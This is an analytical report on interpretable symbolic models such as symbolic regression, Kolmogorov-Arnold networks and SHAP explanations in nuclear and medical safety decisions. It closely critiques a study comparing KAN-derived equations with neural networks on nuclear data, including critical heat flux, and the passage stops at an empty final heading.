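# Interpretable symbolic models in nuclear, medical and engineering safety decisions, and what different audiences need from an explanation

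## What is a symbolic model, and what does it mean to understand one?

A symbolic model is a predictive model that a person can read and work through by hand. It may be an equation, a points score, a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Intensive care doctors use points scores to estimate how likely a patient is to die, and engineers use equations to work out how hard they can run a machine. The usual alternative today is a neural network, which has many layers of fitted numbers and a calculation too long for anyone to follow.

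People can read a symbolic model without understanding it. A nurse can add up a score without knowing where the points came from, and a formula that satisfies a reactor designer may mean nothing to someone who lives next to the reactor. Advocates of symbolic models argue that people responsible for safety should not have to depend on a calculation they cannot follow. They say that regulators, engineers and clinicians who can read a model can check it, which gives them better grounds for trust than good test results alone. This argument is plausible, but it treats reading a model as understanding it.

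### The main forms

An invented example shows how the forms relate. A hospital wants to predict a patient's risk of a complication after surgery from whether the patient is over 75 and whether they have kidney disease. In its records, the risk is 4% for patients with neither factor, 6% for those with kidney disease only, 10% for those over 75 without kidney disease, and 20% for those with both.

| Form | The hospital's model |
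|---|---|
| Equation | Risk (%) = 4 + 6A + 2K + 8AK, where A is 1 for a patient over 75, K is 1 for a patient with kidney disease, and each is otherwise 0 |
| Decision tree | Over 75? If yes, kidney disease? Yes: 20%. No: 10%. If not over 75, kidney disease? Yes: 6%. No: 4% |
| Rule list | If over 75 with kidney disease, 20%. Otherwise, if over 75, 10%. Otherwise, if kidney disease, 6%. Otherwise, 4% |
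| Points score | Over 75: 2 points. Kidney disease: 1 point. A total of 0 means 4%, 1 means 6%, 2 means 10%, 3 means 20% |
| Additive model | Risk (%) = 2, plus 10 if over 75, plus 6 if kidney disease |

The equation, the tree, the rule list and the score give identical predictions, but the additive model's predictions differ. It is a sum of separate curves, one for each input (here each curve has two values, because each input is a yes or a no). If the four groups are the same size, its best fit is off by two percentage points in each group, because the combined effect of age and kidney disease is worse than the sum of their separate effects, which the model cannot represent. Modellers can fix this by adding a term for the pair.

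The choice of form depends on the data and on who will use the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recommends trees and rule lists for categorical variables that combine in complicated ways, and additive models for continuous measurements such as those in large sets of medical records. Scores are common in medicine and criminal justice because people can memorise them. This advice assumes a small model, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, counts these forms as comprehensible only when they have a limited number of parameters.

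Engineers mostly work with equations. They use "correlation" to mean an equation fitted to experiments for use within stated limits, not the statistical measure of how closely two quantities move together. Those limits are the equation's range of validity, the input values for which tests have shown that it holds.

Some of the most important correlations in nuclear power predict the critical heat flux (CHF), the heat flow at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface well. At that point a layer of vapour cuts the surface off from the liquid, heat transfer drops sharply, and the surface can overheat, so reactor fuel has to stay below the CHF. Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh (2025), in *Opening the Black-Box*, predict the CHF from six inputs: the pressure, the channel's diameter and heated length, the water's flow rate per unit of channel area, the inlet water temperature, and the outlet quality,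 which is roughly the share of the flow that comes out as steam.

### How a computer finds an equation

In symbolic regression, a computer searches for both the form of an equation and the numbers in it, whereas in ordinary curve fitting a person picks the form and the computer finds only the numbers. Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, illustrate the difference with the electric force between two charged particles. A weighted sum of the two charges and the distance is easy to read, but it has the wrong form. A neural network would probably predict the force well, but nobody could read the formula it learned. An ideal symbolic regression would return the textbook law, in which the force is a constant times the product of the two charges, divided by the square of the distance.

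The search usually imitates evolution. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used program that works this way. PySR stores each candidate equation as a tree. For x·x − cos(x), the minus sign is at the top, with the multiplication on one branch, the cosine on the other, and the x's at the ends. Each symbol is a node, so this equation has six nodes.

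The program starts with thousands of random three-node equations, such as 3.2 + x. It draws a dozen of them, compares their errors on the data and usually picks the best. Then it changes a copy of the winner. A mutation might turn a plus into a times, nudge a constant, or add or delete a branch; a crossover swaps branches between two winners. The new equation replaces the oldest in the population rather than the worst, which helps to stop the population from settling too early on one form. After many such rounds, the program simplifies the equations and tunes their constants by conventional optimisation. It does not simplify at every step, because a useless expression can be one mutation away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x is zero, but a mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y.

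Left to itself, a search like this favours long equations, which can bend themselves around the noise in the data. The traditional cure is to add a penalty for length, so that the program minimises the error plus a fixed amount for every node. Suppose the data really do come from x·x − cos(x), without noise, for x between −1 and 1. Some candidates would then score as follows, with the typical error worked out as a root mean square:

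| Equation | Nodes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.51 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.33 − cos(x) | 4 | 0.30 |
| x·x − 0.84 | 5 | 0.14 |
| x·x − cos(x) | 6 | 0 |

The true equation wins easily with a penalty of 0.01 per node, but a penalty of 0.1 favors the constant, which does not depend on x. To avoid relying on a single penalty, PySR adjusts it during the search so that it keeps exploring both short and long equations, then returns the most accurate equation it found at each length. The useful ones are on the Pareto frontier, which *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines as the equations that no other candidate beats on both simplicity and accuracy, and someone still has to choose one of them.

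Counting nodes is a crude measure of simplicity. Cranmer points out that a function called the dilogarithm is commonplace to a particle physicist and very odd to a specialist in fluids, and PySR therefore lets users set their own costs for each symbol. Even a short equation can be hard to make sense of. In a test reported in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), the right answer was 1/(γ − 1), and PySR returned, with the constants rounded here:

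1 / [ (γ / (γ − 1.053))^0.00000004 × (γ − √cos(−γ + γ)) ]

This formula simplifies to the right answer, because the tiny exponent makes the first factor practically 1 and the square root of the cosine of zero is also 1. Anybody with a calculator could use the formula correctly for years without noticing that it simplifies.

The equations a user gets to choose from also depend on the program that produced them. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) lists the equations that different programs found from the same data, and they barely resemble one another. PySR's equation had a typical test error of 0.246, while BSR's was a sum of unrelated-looking terms with an error of 0.707. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, warn that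 a search can find equations that fit well but have no physical meaning, and that such equations can fail badly outside the data. They also think that an equation that captures the underlying physics may extrapolate better than other models. A safety engineer can't tell the two kinds apart just by reading the equations.

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is another way to get an equation from data, besides symbolic regression. It learns a curve of one variable on each connection, and named functions can then replace these curves.

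### Explaining a neural network afterwards

A neural network is technically an equation too. It takes weighted sums of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function to them, and repeats the process through its layers. Its size makes it a black-box model, one whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. Secrecy can also make a model a black box, even a simple points score that a company refuses to publish. Rudin and colleagues count COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending, as a black box because only its designers know the formula.

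A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It takes a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players and applies the rule to divide a prediction among the inputs.

Suppose the hospital's four predictions come from a neural network, so nobody can see the equation. Half the patients are over 75, half have kidney disease, and the two are unrelated, so the average prediction is 10%. The prediction for a patient with both is 20%, and SHAP divides the ten-point difference between age and kidney disease. If the patient's age is revealed first, the expected prediction rises from 10% to 15%, the average for patients over 75 without kidney disease (10%) and with it (20%). Revealing the kidney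 disease then raises it to 20%, so each input gets five points. In the opposite order, kidney disease raises the expected prediction from 10% to 13%, and age raises it from 13% to 20%. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives age (5 + 7)/2 = 6 points and kidney disease (5 + 3)/2 = 4. These points and the average prediction add up to the patient's prediction, 10 + 6 + 4 = 20.

Lundberg and Lee show that this averaging is the only way to divide a prediction among the inputs so that the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. With many inputs, the full calculation takes a lot of computation, so programs estimate the shares, often by assuming that the inputs vary independently, which is frequently untrue of real data.

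The SHAP values are correct but easy to misread. A doctor who sees "kidney disease: 4 points" may conclude that the same patient without kidney disease would have a risk of 16%, but the model predicts 10%. It is also impossible to work out the model from the SHAP values. A quite different model, with a risk of 12A + 8K, has the same average prediction and gives this patient the same 6 and 4 points, but it predicts 12% for the patient without kidney disease. The values also depend on the comparison group. If the same patient and model are compared against a ward where everyone is over 75 and half have kidney disease, the average prediction is 15%, age gets no points and kidney disease gets 5.

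Rudin and colleagues consider SHAP unnecessary for a readable model because people can already see how it uses each input. Lundberg and Lee agree about simple models: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Panczyk and colleagues still ran SHAP on their KANs as well as on ordinary neural networks. Rudin and colleagues are right about the hospital's equation. But when an equation fills half a page, an engineer learns something from a ranking of the inputs that they would not learn from reading it, so the equation is not a sufficient explanation on its own.

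### Three questions that the word "understand" runs together

People who say they understand a model may mean that they can repeat its calculation, give reasons for an output, or grasp it well enough to do their job. People have one of these kinds of understanding without the others more often than the literature suggests.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes simulating a whole model from understanding its parts. A person can simulate a model if they can hold all of it in mind and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. They understand its parts if each input, number and step has an intuitive meaning. Anyone can follow one patient through a decision tree ten yes-or-no questions deep, but a full tree of that depth has 1,024 end points, too many to hold in mind. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a long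 enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

People can also fail to understand the parts of a small model. In Lipton's example, a weighted sum predicts flu, and the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. Readers can see the weight, but its obvious reading is wrong. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) accordingly tested the two abilities separately, asking people about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves as one variable changes.

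A medical example from Lipton shows that someone can repeat a model's calculation and explain its result without knowing whether to rely on it. A model of the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. If such a model were a score, a nurse could calculate it perfectly and easily explain that a particular result was low because the patient has asthma. But a doctor who knows that hospitals had treated those asthma patients more aggressively will see that the model must not decide who gets that treatment. Rudin and colleagues make the general point that readable models let people decide whether to trust them, and people may well decide not to.

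Writers do not agree on the words for these distinctions. Panczyk and colleagues use "interpretable" for how a model reached its output, in steps a person could reproduce, and "explainable" for why it did. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, nearly reverses these meanings. In that report, an explanation describes the mechanism, and an interpretation gives its meaning for the person who has to act. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which the agency is now revising, uses the words in the same way, as quoted in Wiley Connect's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework*. Rudin and colleagues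 instead distinguish models built to be readable from black boxes explained afterwards. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. Two documents that both require an "interpretable" model may therefore require different things.

This report uses three terms in senses close to those of Panczyk and colleagues. A model is interpretable if a person can follow and repeat every step from input to output. It is explainable if someone can give reasons for its output, using a separate method if necessary. It is comprehensible to an audience if that audience understands enough about how and why the model works to do its own job. Panczyk and colleagues instead call a model comprehensible if it is both interpretable and explainable. This report includes the audience in the definition because a model can meet both conditions while the person who depends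 on it still doesn't understand it.

### Who has to understand it, and for what decision

An audience here is a group that needs an explanation for its own task. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car processed its sensor readings, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An answer for one of them is of little use to the others. Whether people can make their decision well is a better test of an explanation than whether they say they are satisfied with it. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people accepted empty explanations as long as they had the form of an explanation.

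A nuclear plant's design engineer decides how much margin to leave below the critical heat flux. A regulator decides whether to accept the model behind that margin as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A control room operator may have to decide within minutes whether to reduce power. In a hospital, a clinician decides whether to treat, and a patient decides whether to consent. If something goes wrong, an accident investigator has to establish what the model predicted, what inputs it used, and whether anyone should have acted differently.

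A printed equation is probably most useful to the investigator, because anyone can use it to recompute a prediction from logged inputs years later. The regulator also needs the experiments behind the equation and its range of validity. The operator needs to know how close the plant is to the limit and whether the model still applies in the present conditions, and the equation doesn't show either. The patient with a 20% risk can see all four terms of the hospital's formula and still not know whether to have the operation.

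## What happened when equations were compared with neural networks on nuclear data?

In April 2025, Panczyk and colleagues, nuclear engineers at the University of Michigan, released a study comparing equations with neural networks on eight nuclear power datasets. The equations came from Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, funded the work through a university research program. The study mainly concludes that the equations predict about as well as neural networks, that people can read them, and that they capture real physics.

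The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal. *SINDy-KANs* (2026), a paper on a related method, still cites it as a preprint. The team planned to release its code and data only at a late stage of peer review.

### How a KAN becomes an equation

KANs take their name from a 1957 theorem about continuous functions of several variables. It shows that any such function is a sum of one-variable functions, each applied to a sum of other one-variable functions. For n inputs, each between 0 and 1:

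f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q( ψ_q1(x₁) + ψ_q2(x₂) + … + ψ_qn(xₙ) ), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1

Each ψ is a curve that depends on a single input, and each Φ is a curve applied to one of the sums. Even multiplication can be written this way, because the product of x and y equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. The inner curves are x, y and −y, the outer curves are u²/4 and −u²/4, and the only other operation is addition.

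The theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist but gives no recipe for finding them, as Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbolic—KAN*. The curves may also be too jagged for the usual training methods, which follow slopes. Panczyk and colleagues blame this, along with weak computers, for some sixty years of neglect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, avoided the problem by assuming that most functions people care about are smooth. Their networks can also have more layers and curves than the formula does. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular KAN will fit well.

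The nodes of a KAN only add, because the curves on its connections replace both the weights and the fixed nonlinear function of an ordinary neural network. At first each curve is a spline, which is a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly, plus a standard base function b:

φ(x) = w_b·b(x) + w_s·(c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …)

The B's are fixed bumps spread across the input's range, and training adjusts the c's and w's. In the CHF network, each curve had 11 bumps and therefore 13 adjustable numbers.

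Panczyk and colleagues rescaled the inputs and outputs to run from 0 to 1 and set aside 30% of the data for testing. They trained the curves with a penalty that discourages unnecessary curves. Then they pruned the network by deleting the parts that contributed little, and retrained the remaining curves.

The last step replaces each spline with a named function. The program tries x², the sine, the logarithm and many others, stretching and shifting each function g to fit the spline in the form a·g(bx + c) + d. Substituting the chosen functions into one another then gives a single equation.

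The named function that best fits a spline may not mean anything. Between 0 and 1, cos(x) and 1 − 0.46x² differ by at most about 0.01, so either could replace the same spline, but at x = 3 the cosine is −0.99 and the other function is −3.14. Some splines don't resemble any named function. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN on sin(x)/x, which a network with a multiplication node can represent as sin(x) times 1/x. The KAN predicted accurately, but none of the curves it relied on closely matched a short formula. They also object that the usual program converts each curve without regard to the rest of the network, where a small error in an early curve changes the inputs to later ones. Both they and Faroughi and colleagues have since built KANs that choose named functions during training.

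Users can set how strongly the program favours simple functions. Panczyk and colleagues chose the lowest setting, which puts accuracy first, and let the program pick from its whole library. They also tried up to 200 combinations of training settings for each dataset and kept the one with the best score. The accuracy of the finished equation counted for 80% of the score and the accuracy of the splines for 20%. They describe this weighting as a way to optimise for interpretability, but no part of the score rewarded a short equation. The study therefore shows how accurate a KAN equation can be when length hardly matters, but not how much accuracy a shorter one would lose. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reservoir Water Temperatures* (2025) is more informative because it includes ten simple KAN models and ten complex ones that were more accurate but harder to interpret.

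### The eight datasets

Only the CHF data come entirely from experiments. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) describes the NRC's database as 24,579 measurements made over 60 years, all in water-cooled tubes, with CHF values from 50 to 16,339 kilowatts per square metre. The other seven datasets come wholly or partly from calculations, so a model that fits them well mostly reproduces the output of a computer code. Such a model is still useful because a standard code can take 20 to 30 minutes to calculate the power distribution in a reactor core, while an equation takes almost no time.

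The table gives the results on the test data. The mean error is the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the model accounts for, so 1 is perfect. For datasets with several outputs, the figures are averages over the outputs that Panczyk and colleagues report, which are nine of the 22 for power control.

| What the models predict | Inputs, outputs | Mean error: equation / neural network | R²: equation / neural network |
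|---|---|---|---|
| Critical heat flux | 6, 1 | 7.09% / 1.49% | 0.990 / 0.999 |
| Heat conduction: temperature at the centre of the fuel | 7, 1 | 0.57% / 0.70% | 0.996 / 0.953 |
| Fuel performance: gas, temperatures and deformation as power rises | 13, 4 | 0.17% / 0.20% | 0.989 / 0.982 |
| Boiling water reactor: chain reaction and power peaks in a small core | 9, 5 | 3.94% / 1.49% | 0.906 / 0.878 |
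| Microreactor: neutron flux in each quarter of the core | 8, 4 | 0.14% / 0.20% | 0.989 / 0.976 |
| Power control: power of each fuel element, with the core split into three regions | 6, 22 | 0.09% / 0.04% | 0.992 / 0.998 |
| Nuclear safety: power and temperatures after a control rod shoots out | 4, 4 | 1.95% / 0.89% | 0.994 / 0.992 |
| Cross-sections: how well a fuel assembly sustains a chain reaction | 8, 1 | 0.004% / 0.003% | 0.9999 / 0.9998 |

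The equations had a higher R² on six of the eight datasets, but the neural networks had a lower mean error on five.

### Were the two really comparable?

Panczyk and colleagues call the two kinds of model comparable in accuracy when the number of outputs is small. For CHF, they write that the neural network did better "just slightly", by 0.009 in R². But R² measures errors relative to the spread of the data, and CHF values vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 1,300 kW/m², so almost any decent model would get a high R². The root-mean-square error was 131 kW/m² for the equation and 35 kW/m² for the neural network, and the equation's mean percentage error was nearly five times the network's. These accuracies aren't comparable for an engineer's purposes, because a less accurate model needs a bigger margin below the limit. The published figures also don't show how often either model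 overpredicts CHF, which is the more dangerous error.

Much of the lost accuracy came from converting the KAN's splines into named functions. In the tuning runs for CHF, the KAN left about 0.3% of the variation unexplained before conversion and about 0.9% after, compared with 0.07% for the neural network. Conversion also raised the unexplained share from 4% to 9% on the boiling water reactor data, but it made little difference on most datasets and improved accuracy on heat conduction.

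The neural network for CHF did this well without being tuned afresh. Panczyk and colleagues tuned the KANs themselves but took the neural networks' settings from an earlier study. The CHF settings match those in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Prediction*, a worked example for the machine learning library pyMAISE. The example's developers found them by searching with 2,000 training samples, which they had produced by adding random noise to real measurements. A network tuned on the full database might do better still. The KANs may also have had an advantage in the scoring. The study describes a training set and a test set but no third set for tuning, so Panczyk and colleagues may have used the test data to choose which KAN to keep.

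The equation's best result was on heat conduction, where its R² was 0.996 against the neural network's 0.953. The average errors were much closer, at about 7 degrees for the equation and 9 for the network, but the root mean square errors were 9 and 32 degrees. A gap like that usually means that a few of the network's predictions were badly wrong, which is a serious fault in a model used to keep temperatures within a limit. The equation was therefore the better model here, although better settings might have fixed the network.

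The boiling water reactor result is weaker evidence for the equations than their average R² suggests. That average is higher than the neural network's only because of one output, a measure of how unevenly the core produces power, on which the equations scored 0.78 and the network 0.47. The network had a lower mean percentage error on all five outputs. For two of the power peaks, the equations were off by almost 8% on average and the network by 2.6%.

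KANs also performed poorly with many outputs at once. The power control data, from simulations of a research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have six inputs (the control blade positions) and 22 outputs. A single KAN for the whole core reached an R² of only about 0.74. Panczyk and colleagues divided the core into three regions with a separate KAN for each, which raised R² to between 0.97 and 0.998. In one region the equations' average errors were still two to seven times the neural network's, but none exceeded 0.3%, so the difference would rarely matter.

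It is fair to call the equations and neural networks "comparable" on the fuel, microreactor and cross-section data and on most of the power control data, where both were very accurate, but not on CHF, the only dataset from real experiments.

### Did the equations learn physics?

Besides accuracy, Panczyk and colleagues compared which inputs the equations and neural networks relied on. They used SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to each prediction, then ranked the inputs by the average size of their contributions over the test data. For most datasets, the two models' rankings largely agreed. On the boiling water reactor data, for example, both models relied most on the position of the control rods, as a reactor physicist would expect.

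For CHF, inlet temperature mattered most in the equation, while flow rate mattered most in the neural network. Pressure and outlet quality each had an average share of nearly 0.06 in the equation, but in the neural network pressure had about 0.01 and quality about 0.03. Pressure, quality and inlet temperature depend on one another physically, and Panczyk and colleagues argue that the neural network gives pressure too little weight. They say that its low share, taken at face value, would mean that the calculation hardly differs between a pressurised water reactor and a boiling water reactor, which is plainly false. They conclude that KANs learn "real, physical relations" from experiments, while neural networks are only statistically accurate.

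This doesn't follow, because SHAP measures how much a model uses an input, and when several inputs carry overlapping information, a model can rely on one and neglect another without losing accuracy. In their review of earlier work, Panczyk and colleagues warn that such rankings need not have any physical significance. They also cite an experiment in which removing the inlet temperature made a neural network rely more on pressure and quality, so a network can evidently use pressure when the inlet temperature is unavailable.

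There is also a physical reason to expect pressure to have a small share. In a steady test on an evenly heated tube, practically all the heat goes into the water, so conservation of energy fixes the heat flux:

heat flux = G·D·(h_out − h_in) / (4L)

G is the flow rate per unit of channel area, D and L are the tube's diameter and heated length, and h_in and h_out are the energy content (enthalpy) per kilogram of water entering and leaving the tube. Inlet temperature and pressure give h_in, and outlet quality and pressure give h_out, so the CHF can be calculated from the six inputs without knowing when boiling fails. One of pyMAISE's samples is a tube 8.06 mm wide and 1.04 m long with a flow of 2,031 kilograms per square metre per second. Based on steam tables, each kilogram of water gains about 951 kilojoules. The formula gives 2,031 × 0.00806 × 951 / (4 × 1.04), or about 3,740 kW/m², and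 the sample's listed CHF is 3,725 kW/m².

According to pyMAISE's description of the data, the flow rate varies more than 400-fold, whereas pressure enters this formula only through the properties of water. A model that had learned the formula would probably give flow much more weight than pressure, as the neural network did. Nobody has shown that the network learned energy conservation, but its ranking of the inputs fits the physics at least as well as the equation's. The formula also makes the accuracy of both models less impressive, because a designer doesn't know the outlet quality at the CHF before knowing the CHF, and would have to guess one and correct it repeatedly.

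Panczyk and colleagues interpret the rankings in opposite ways for CHF and heat conduction. For CHF, they take the equation's use of more inputs as a sign that it captures physics. For heat conduction, the equation used only four of the seven inputs that generated the data, and they count this as a welcome simplification. One of the missing inputs is the temperature at the fuel's boundary. Raising it must make the centre hotter, but the equation predicts no change. The omission may do little harm if the boundary temperature barely varied in the data, but an equation without it has not recovered the physics of the fuel rod.

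Panczyk and colleagues' best evidence comes from the cross-section data. The neural network used all eight inputs, while the equation left out three and still had an R² above 0.999. Those three describe kinds of neutron scattering that physicists already know have little effect on the result, so pruning removed the right inputs in this case. Even so, a KAN doesn't produce one definite law for each dataset. The researchers saw small differences between models trained with the same settings and random seed, which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the equations do not depend on the seed.

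### The claim about trust

Panczyk and colleagues point out that anyone can put numbers into the heat conduction equation and reproduce its prediction. They argue that this lets regulators, engineers, doctors and scientists "truly understand, manage, and trust such a model". The study had no participants, so it did not test whether regulators reviewing the equations, or engineers using them to make decisions, would respond this way.

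Some of the practical advantages listed for the equation don't depend on anyone reading it. It is quick to evaluate and has exact derivatives, which are useful for real-time control. Neural networks are also quick, and the standard way of training them already relies on computing their derivatives, so the equation's real advantage over them is that it can be printed.

Panczyk and colleagues concede that their equation for critical heat flux is harder to understand at first glance than W-3, an established correlation for the same quantity. One of their boiling water reactor equations needed seven auxiliary expressions to fit on the page. They still count such an equation as interpretable, but accept that nobody could work through a long enough one in a reasonable time. Lipton's warning about long rule lists applies to equations too. According to Faroughi and colleagues, a deep KAN written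 out in full can be as opaque as an ordinary neural network. Bagrow and Bongard note that even if every curve in a KAN is simple, the curves can still combine into a cumbersome expression.

Patients are the hardest audience to explain a model to. Panczyk and colleagues say that showing a patient a lengthy equation would not make the model comprehensible, and they ask for research on how to adapt equations to specific audiences. This is a large concession, because the equations are supposed to help doctors, among others, and a doctor who relies on a model has to explain its result to a patient who will probably never work through the formula.

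Panczyk and colleagues also warn that both kinds of model only interpolated between data points, so the equations can't be relied on outside the range of the data. W-3 has the same weakness. They suggest that adding data and retraining could extend a KAN equation's range, and that statistical methods could estimate its uncertainty, though these would make the formula more complicated. Until then, users have to get the limits from another source. According to pyMAISE, the CHF database has no tubes wider than 16 mm. The KAN equation will still give a CHF for a 25 mm tube, with no indication that the result lacks experimental support.

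## If a person can calculate with a formula, do they understand it?

Panczyk and colleagues print three of their KAN equations in full, for the critical heat flux, the temperature at the centre of a fuel rod, and a measure of how unevenly a small reactor core heats its water. Anyone can therefore put numbers in and check the results, as a reviewer would. Doing so exposes several faults that the study does not mention, and also shows how much a person can miss about a formula while calculating with it correctly. These findings depend on the equations as printed in the preprint, which may contain misprints.

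### Putting numbers into the critical heat flux equation

The KAN equation is easier to take in if it is split into three pieces, A, B and C:

CHF = 0.0358·A⁵ + 0.0233·B⁴ − 0.4537·|C| + 0.0145

A = −tan(1.4154T + 2.5774) + 0.9336·tanh(4.4497X − 1.6801) + 0.8381·arcsin(1.764P − 0.999) − 0.4316

B = 0.4465·ln(4.2995 − 3.7156T) − 0.4027·ln(1.6L + 0.004) + 0.39·ln(7G + 0.02) + 0.1789·arctan(3.7926X − 1.9798) + 0.0969·artanh(1.956P − 0.9857) + 0.8565 − 1/(0.815D + 1)²

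C = 0.0235·tanh(9.6G − 2.052) + 0.018·arctan(9.7986X − 6.34) + 0.0061

T is the inlet temperature, X the outlet quality, P the pressure, L the heated length, G the flow rate and D the diameter. These variables and the CHF are each scaled from 0 at the lowest value in the data to 1 at the highest, so none of them is in physical units.

Panczyk and colleagues print the older W-3 correlation beside it:

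CHF = [2.022 − 0.06238P + (0.1722 − 0.01427P)·exp((18.177 − 0.5987P)X)] × [(0.1484 − 1.596X + 0.1729X|X|)·2.326G + 3271] × [1.157 − 0.869X] × [0.2664 + 0.8357·exp(−124.1D)] × [0.8258 + 0.0003413(h_f − h_in)]

W-3 takes physical units: megapascals, metres, kilograms per square metre per second and, for the last bracket, kilojoules per kilogram. That bracket measures how far the incoming water is below boiling. W-3 is a product of five factors, and an engineer can read some of them separately. According to the fourth, for example, widening a channel from 8 to 12 mm lowers the CHF by 21% if nothing else changes. The KAN equation has 37 fitted numbers and W-3 has 18. The neural network has 71,014, according to pyMAISE.

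To use the KAN equation on a real tube, an engineer needs the lowest and highest values of each of the seven quantities. The preprint omits these ranges, but pyMAISE lists them. One of pyMAISE's sample tubes is 7.59 mm wide and 0.767 m long, at a pressure of 14.25 MPa, with a flow of 4,037 kg/m²s, an inlet temperature of 292.9 °C and an outlet quality of 0.025. With pyMAISE's ranges, A is −1.103, B is 1.843 and C is 0.0068. These give a scaled CHF of 0.2216, or 3,059 kW/m², compared with the listed value of 3,091 kW/m².

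That is a good result, but it depends on using the right ranges. The full database has wider ones, set out in the specification for an international benchmark run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024, in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*). The longest tube in the full database is 20 m, while pyMAISE's is 15 m. With the full database's ranges, the same equation gives about 5,320 kW/m² for the same tube, which is 72% too high, and an overestimate is the dangerous kind of error. Anyone using the printed formula therefore needs 14 more numbers to calculate safely.

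### What reading the equations turns up

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, is defined only for numbers between −1 and 1, so B has no value once the scaled pressure passes about 1.015, or 20.3 MPa. The data stop at 20 MPa. Between 20 and 20.3 MPa, the prediction climbs without limit, although nothing special happens to water at 20.3 MPa (its critical point, where liquid and steam become indistinguishable, is at about 22.1 MPa). A pressurised water reactor normally runs at about 15.5 MPa, so this would not matter from day to day, but an analyst studying an accident in which the pressure rises would want to know about it.

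The failure is useful in a way, because it stops people from using the equation far above the tested pressures. But this was luck, since the program picked artanh because it fitted one curve well. The equation has no similar limit on the tube's diameter.

The fuel temperature equation has more serious problems. Slightly rearranged, it is:

T = 4.0045·(1 − S)³ + 0.1707·sign[1.3229·sign(9q − 4.904) − 0.0077 + 0.1071·exp(−100(0.38 − L)²)] − 3.6878

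S = −0.0051(1 + 0.1461L)⁵ − 0.0122·tan(2.3733q + 8.217) + 0.0021·tan(2.291m − 1.2526) − 0.0231·arctan(1.521k − 0.6516)

Here q is the heat produced per unit length of rod, m the coolant flow, L the length of the fuel and k its thermal conductivity, all scaled from 0 to 1. The sign function is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

The right answer is known in this case, because a calculation produced the data. If the conductivity is constant, the steps that Panczyk and colleagues list reduce, at the far end of the rod, to a single line in physical units:

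centre temperature = T_in + q·L/(m·C_p) + q/(4πk)

T_in is the boundary temperature where the coolant enters and C_p is the heat capacity. Fuel that conducts heat better has a cooler centre, but the KAN equation has this trend backwards. Raising the conductivity k raises the arctangent and lowers S, which raises the temperature. Going from the lowest conductivity to the highest adds about 0.37 of the whole temperature range. The equation does have the right trends for heat rate, flow and length, and it correctly leaves out the fuel's radius, which cancels at the centre.

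The sign function causes the other oddity: when the scaled heat rate passes 0.545, the predicted temperature jumps by 0.341 of its range. The study's error figures imply that the temperature has a standard deviation of about 145 degrees. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so the range is at least 290 degrees and the jump at least 99. The temperature of a real fuel rod doesn't jump like this, and it is hard to see how an equation that does could have a typical error under 9 degrees, as the study reports. The most likely explanation is a misprint, which might also account for the backwards conductivity. The part of the equation containing exp has no effect, because it never exceeds 0.107 and so cannot change the sign of a number near 1.32.

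Panczyk and colleagues do not mention any of this. They say they struggled to see a direct link between the equation and the numerical method, but they are somewhat reassured that it contains several of the expected variables. They could not have learned of the problem from their SHAP rankings, because ranking inputs by the average size of their effects discards the direction of those effects, so conductivity ranks near the top whether it heats or cools the fuel.

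This is good evidence for printing equations, because a reader working by hand can find a reversed trend, a jump, a term that has no effect and an exact pressure limit. With a neural network, a reader would need the code to find a reversed trend, by varying one input and plotting the output, and could locate the limits only as precisely as they had sampled. But a reader still needed the right background to recognize that the conductivity trend was wrong, and someone without it would have calculated the same temperatures without noticing a problem.

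### What the calculation does not reveal

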